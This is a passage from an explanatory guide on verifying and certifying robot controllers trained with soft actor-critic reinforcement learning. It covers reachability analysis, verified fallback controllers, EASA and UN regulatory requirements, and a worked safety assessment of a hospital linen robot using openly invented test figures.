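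### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis, which works with continuous states, starts from a set of initial states and calculates the set of every state the machine could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines the problem by a neural controller, a model of the dynamics, permitted disturbances, a time horizon, a goal and a set of unsafe states for each step. If none of the calculated sets contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe in that model up to the horizon.

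Exact sets are usually too complicated to compute, so the analysis uses larger, simpler ones, and the errors build up. For example, the cart from the earlier comparison of disturbances moves back by half of its measured position. If it starts within 2 units of its target and the sensor error is at most 1, it will be within 1.5 units after one step and 1.25 after two. A crude calculation that ignores the link between the true position and the measured one gives limits of 3.5, then 5.75, then 9.1, which are correct but too loose to be useful. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early methods often had large errors of this kind.

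Newer methods reduce the errors. *Closing the Loop* uses branch-and-bound, which divides a problem into smaller parts wherever the limits are too loose. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines the forward calculation with a backward one, which finds the states from which the machine could reach a given set. This improved the performance of reachability analysis, but according to the paper, highly precise methods still scale poorly.

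Common test problems in this field have up to about twelve state variables, enough for a simple model of a quadrotor. Halving the range of each of twelve variables divides the state space into 4,096 pieces. The Minitaur's state, which includes past observations and actions, has more than 100 numbers, and halving each range would produce over 10³³ pieces. Branch-and-bound doesn't need to divide every range, but a walking robot with foot contacts is still well beyond these test problems.

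The definition in *Closing the Loop* gives the controller one output for each state, which fits a SAC controller that takes the mean action. A controller that samples from SAC's squashed Gaussian can produce any action in its range, however unlikely, so a worst-case analysis would have to cover them all. Engineers can avoid this by building a fixed noise limit into the controller.

### A simple fallback controller

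When engineers can't verify a learned controller, they can pair it with a simpler fallback that they can verify, such as a braking routine. The SAC controller runs the machine in normal operation. A monitor checks the state at every step and switches to the fallback before it is too late for the fallback to prevent harm.

Proving that the fallback works is only part of the job, because the switch can come too late. Suppose a vehicle is moving towards a wall at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. Once the brakes engage, it stops within 1 metre. If the switch takes 0.2 seconds and the SAC controller is accelerating at 1 metre per second squared, the vehicle needs 1.63 metres. A sensor error of 10 cm raises that to 1.73 metres. On a wet floor that halves the braking force, it needs 2.94 metres. The assessor therefore needs evidence on several points:

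- The fallback succeeds from every state in which the monitor might call on it, including at full speed and with a full load.
- The monitor reacts early enough under the worst permitted delay and sensor error.
- A single sensor fault cannot mislead the SAC controller and the monitor at the same time.
- Control does not jump rapidly back and forth between the two controllers.
- The machine is safe once the fallback has finished. A cart can stop where it is, but a drone cannot simply switch off its motors.

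Tests of the fallback must use the states in which it takes over. A failure limit of 0.1 per cent per takeover needs the support of 3,000 takeovers without a failure. If the fallback takes over once in 100 rollouts, a tester would need about 300,000 ordinary rollouts to see that many takeovers. Starting the tests from recorded takeover states cuts this to 3,000 short runs, as long as the recorded states are representative. Cases where the monitor fails to react need a separate count.

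### What regulators require

In aviation, the rules for learned components are still in preparation. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, which train on fixed data with and without labels. EASA plans to extend it to reinforcement learning later.

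EASA's guidance has moved faster than its proposed rules. In June 2026, the agency released Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on AI, which adds reinforcement learning and considers operations where no person is present (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August. The document is still a proposal, and EASA expects it to inform future rules.

EASA sets out the evidence it expects for AI systems in general in a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities. Applicants should show that the system works safely and reliably within a declared operating domain, using evidence that includes robustness tests, performance monitoring, software version control and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment. Authorities should ask whether the tests cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the applicant selected and labelled the data. SAC does not train on a labelled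 dataset, so an applicant would have to explain the simulator, the reward function and the range of training conditions instead.

The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are preparing a standard, ARP6983/ED-324, to support the certification of aircraft systems that contain machine learning. Its first version will leave a similar gap, because it will cover only frozen models trained by supervised learning, according to The Air Current. A SAC controller can be frozen, but it is trained by reinforcement learning. EUROCAE lists a report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, with a target date of 30 June 2027.

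UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes one of the proposals behind these regulations and lists the main duties. Manufacturers must run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and monitor vehicles after sale. They must also write a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle can drive safely.

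The rules don't set a failure rate for the learned component. According to session notes published by GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on the safety case and on monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Siddartha Khastgir, in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls the approach technology-neutral. A component trained with SAC would therefore face the same requirements as any other. AUTOCRYPT, which sells vehicle-security products, writes in *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026) that the system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver. It adds that if the system asks a person to take over and nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe and controlled state, which means the design must include a fallback.

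*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) offers a framework called AMLAS-RL, which manufacturers can use to build a safety case for reinforcement learning iteratively. Its running example is a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal without colliding with anything.

### A worked assessment

Suppose a hospital wants a wheeled robot to carry linen between wards, and an engineer has trained its controller with SAC. The hospital defines a failure as any contact with a person, or contact with an object at more than 0.5 metres per second. It requires 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000 trips. The figures here are invented.

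The assessor first records what the engineer built:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Controller | Identified weights and software version; 20 actions per second |
| Training objective | Target entropy −2 for two action dimensions; final α of 0.04; penalty of 50 for a collision |
| Form of action | Mean action |
| Seeds | Ten trained; three discarded because they never learned to turn; best of the remaining seven chosen after 500 trips each |
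| Operating conditions | Dry indoor floors, loads up to 60 kg, speeds up to 1.5 metres per second |
| Fallback | Full braking when the measured distance is less than the stopping distance plus a margin |

The final α and the collision penalty belong together in the record, because their ratio affects whether the entropy bonus could outweigh a collision. The number of discarded seeds matters if the hospital retrains, since it suggests that about three in ten new controllers would be unusable. The selection trips don't count as evidence of safety, because the engineer used them to choose the controller.

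The assessor searches for failures before running the tests that count them, and finds that the robot can hit a person who steps out of a doorway while the robot is turning with a full load. The engineer lowers the speed limit near doors. This changes the controller, so all the tests used for the count have to be run on the new version.

The assessor fixes the number of trips in advance and keeps the fallback switched on throughout:

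| Test | Trips | Failures | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, normal conditions | 8,000 | 2 | 0.08% |
| Simulator, load 30% over the limit | 1,000 | 0 | 0.30% |
| Simulator, random noise in distance readings | 1,000 | 3 | 0.77% |
| Simulator, distance readings 10 cm too long | 1,000 | 41 | 5.3% |
| Simulator, corridor partly blocked | 1,000 | 6 | 1.2% |
| Real robot, normal conditions | 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

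Each of the six limits holds with 95 per cent confidence on its own, so the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 30 per cent.

In normal conditions, the simulated robot meets the hospital's requirement. The overloaded robot had no failures, but 1,000 trips are too few to support a failure limit of 0.1 per cent, so the 60 kg load limit stays. The 41 failures with distance readings that were too long happened because the fallback uses the same sensor as the SAC controller and so brakes 10 cm too late. The assessor asks for a second, independent distance sensor for the fallback and a repeat of all the tests with the new hardware.

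Even if the repeated tests give the same results in normal conditions and the second sensor removes most of the failures caused by long readings, the real robot's 300 trips without a failure support only an upper limit of 1 per cent on its failure rate. If it failed on 0.25 per cent of trips, ten times the simulated robot's rate of 0.025 per cent, it would still have a 47 per cent chance of completing 300 trips without a failure. The claim of 0.1 per cent therefore depends on the simulator.

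The assessor allows the robot to operate only with a member of staff walking beside it, ready to press a stop button. A trip counts as a failure if that person has to intervene to prevent a collision. At 40 trips a day, 3,000 trips take 75 days. If the engineer retrains the controller during that time, the count restarts from zero.
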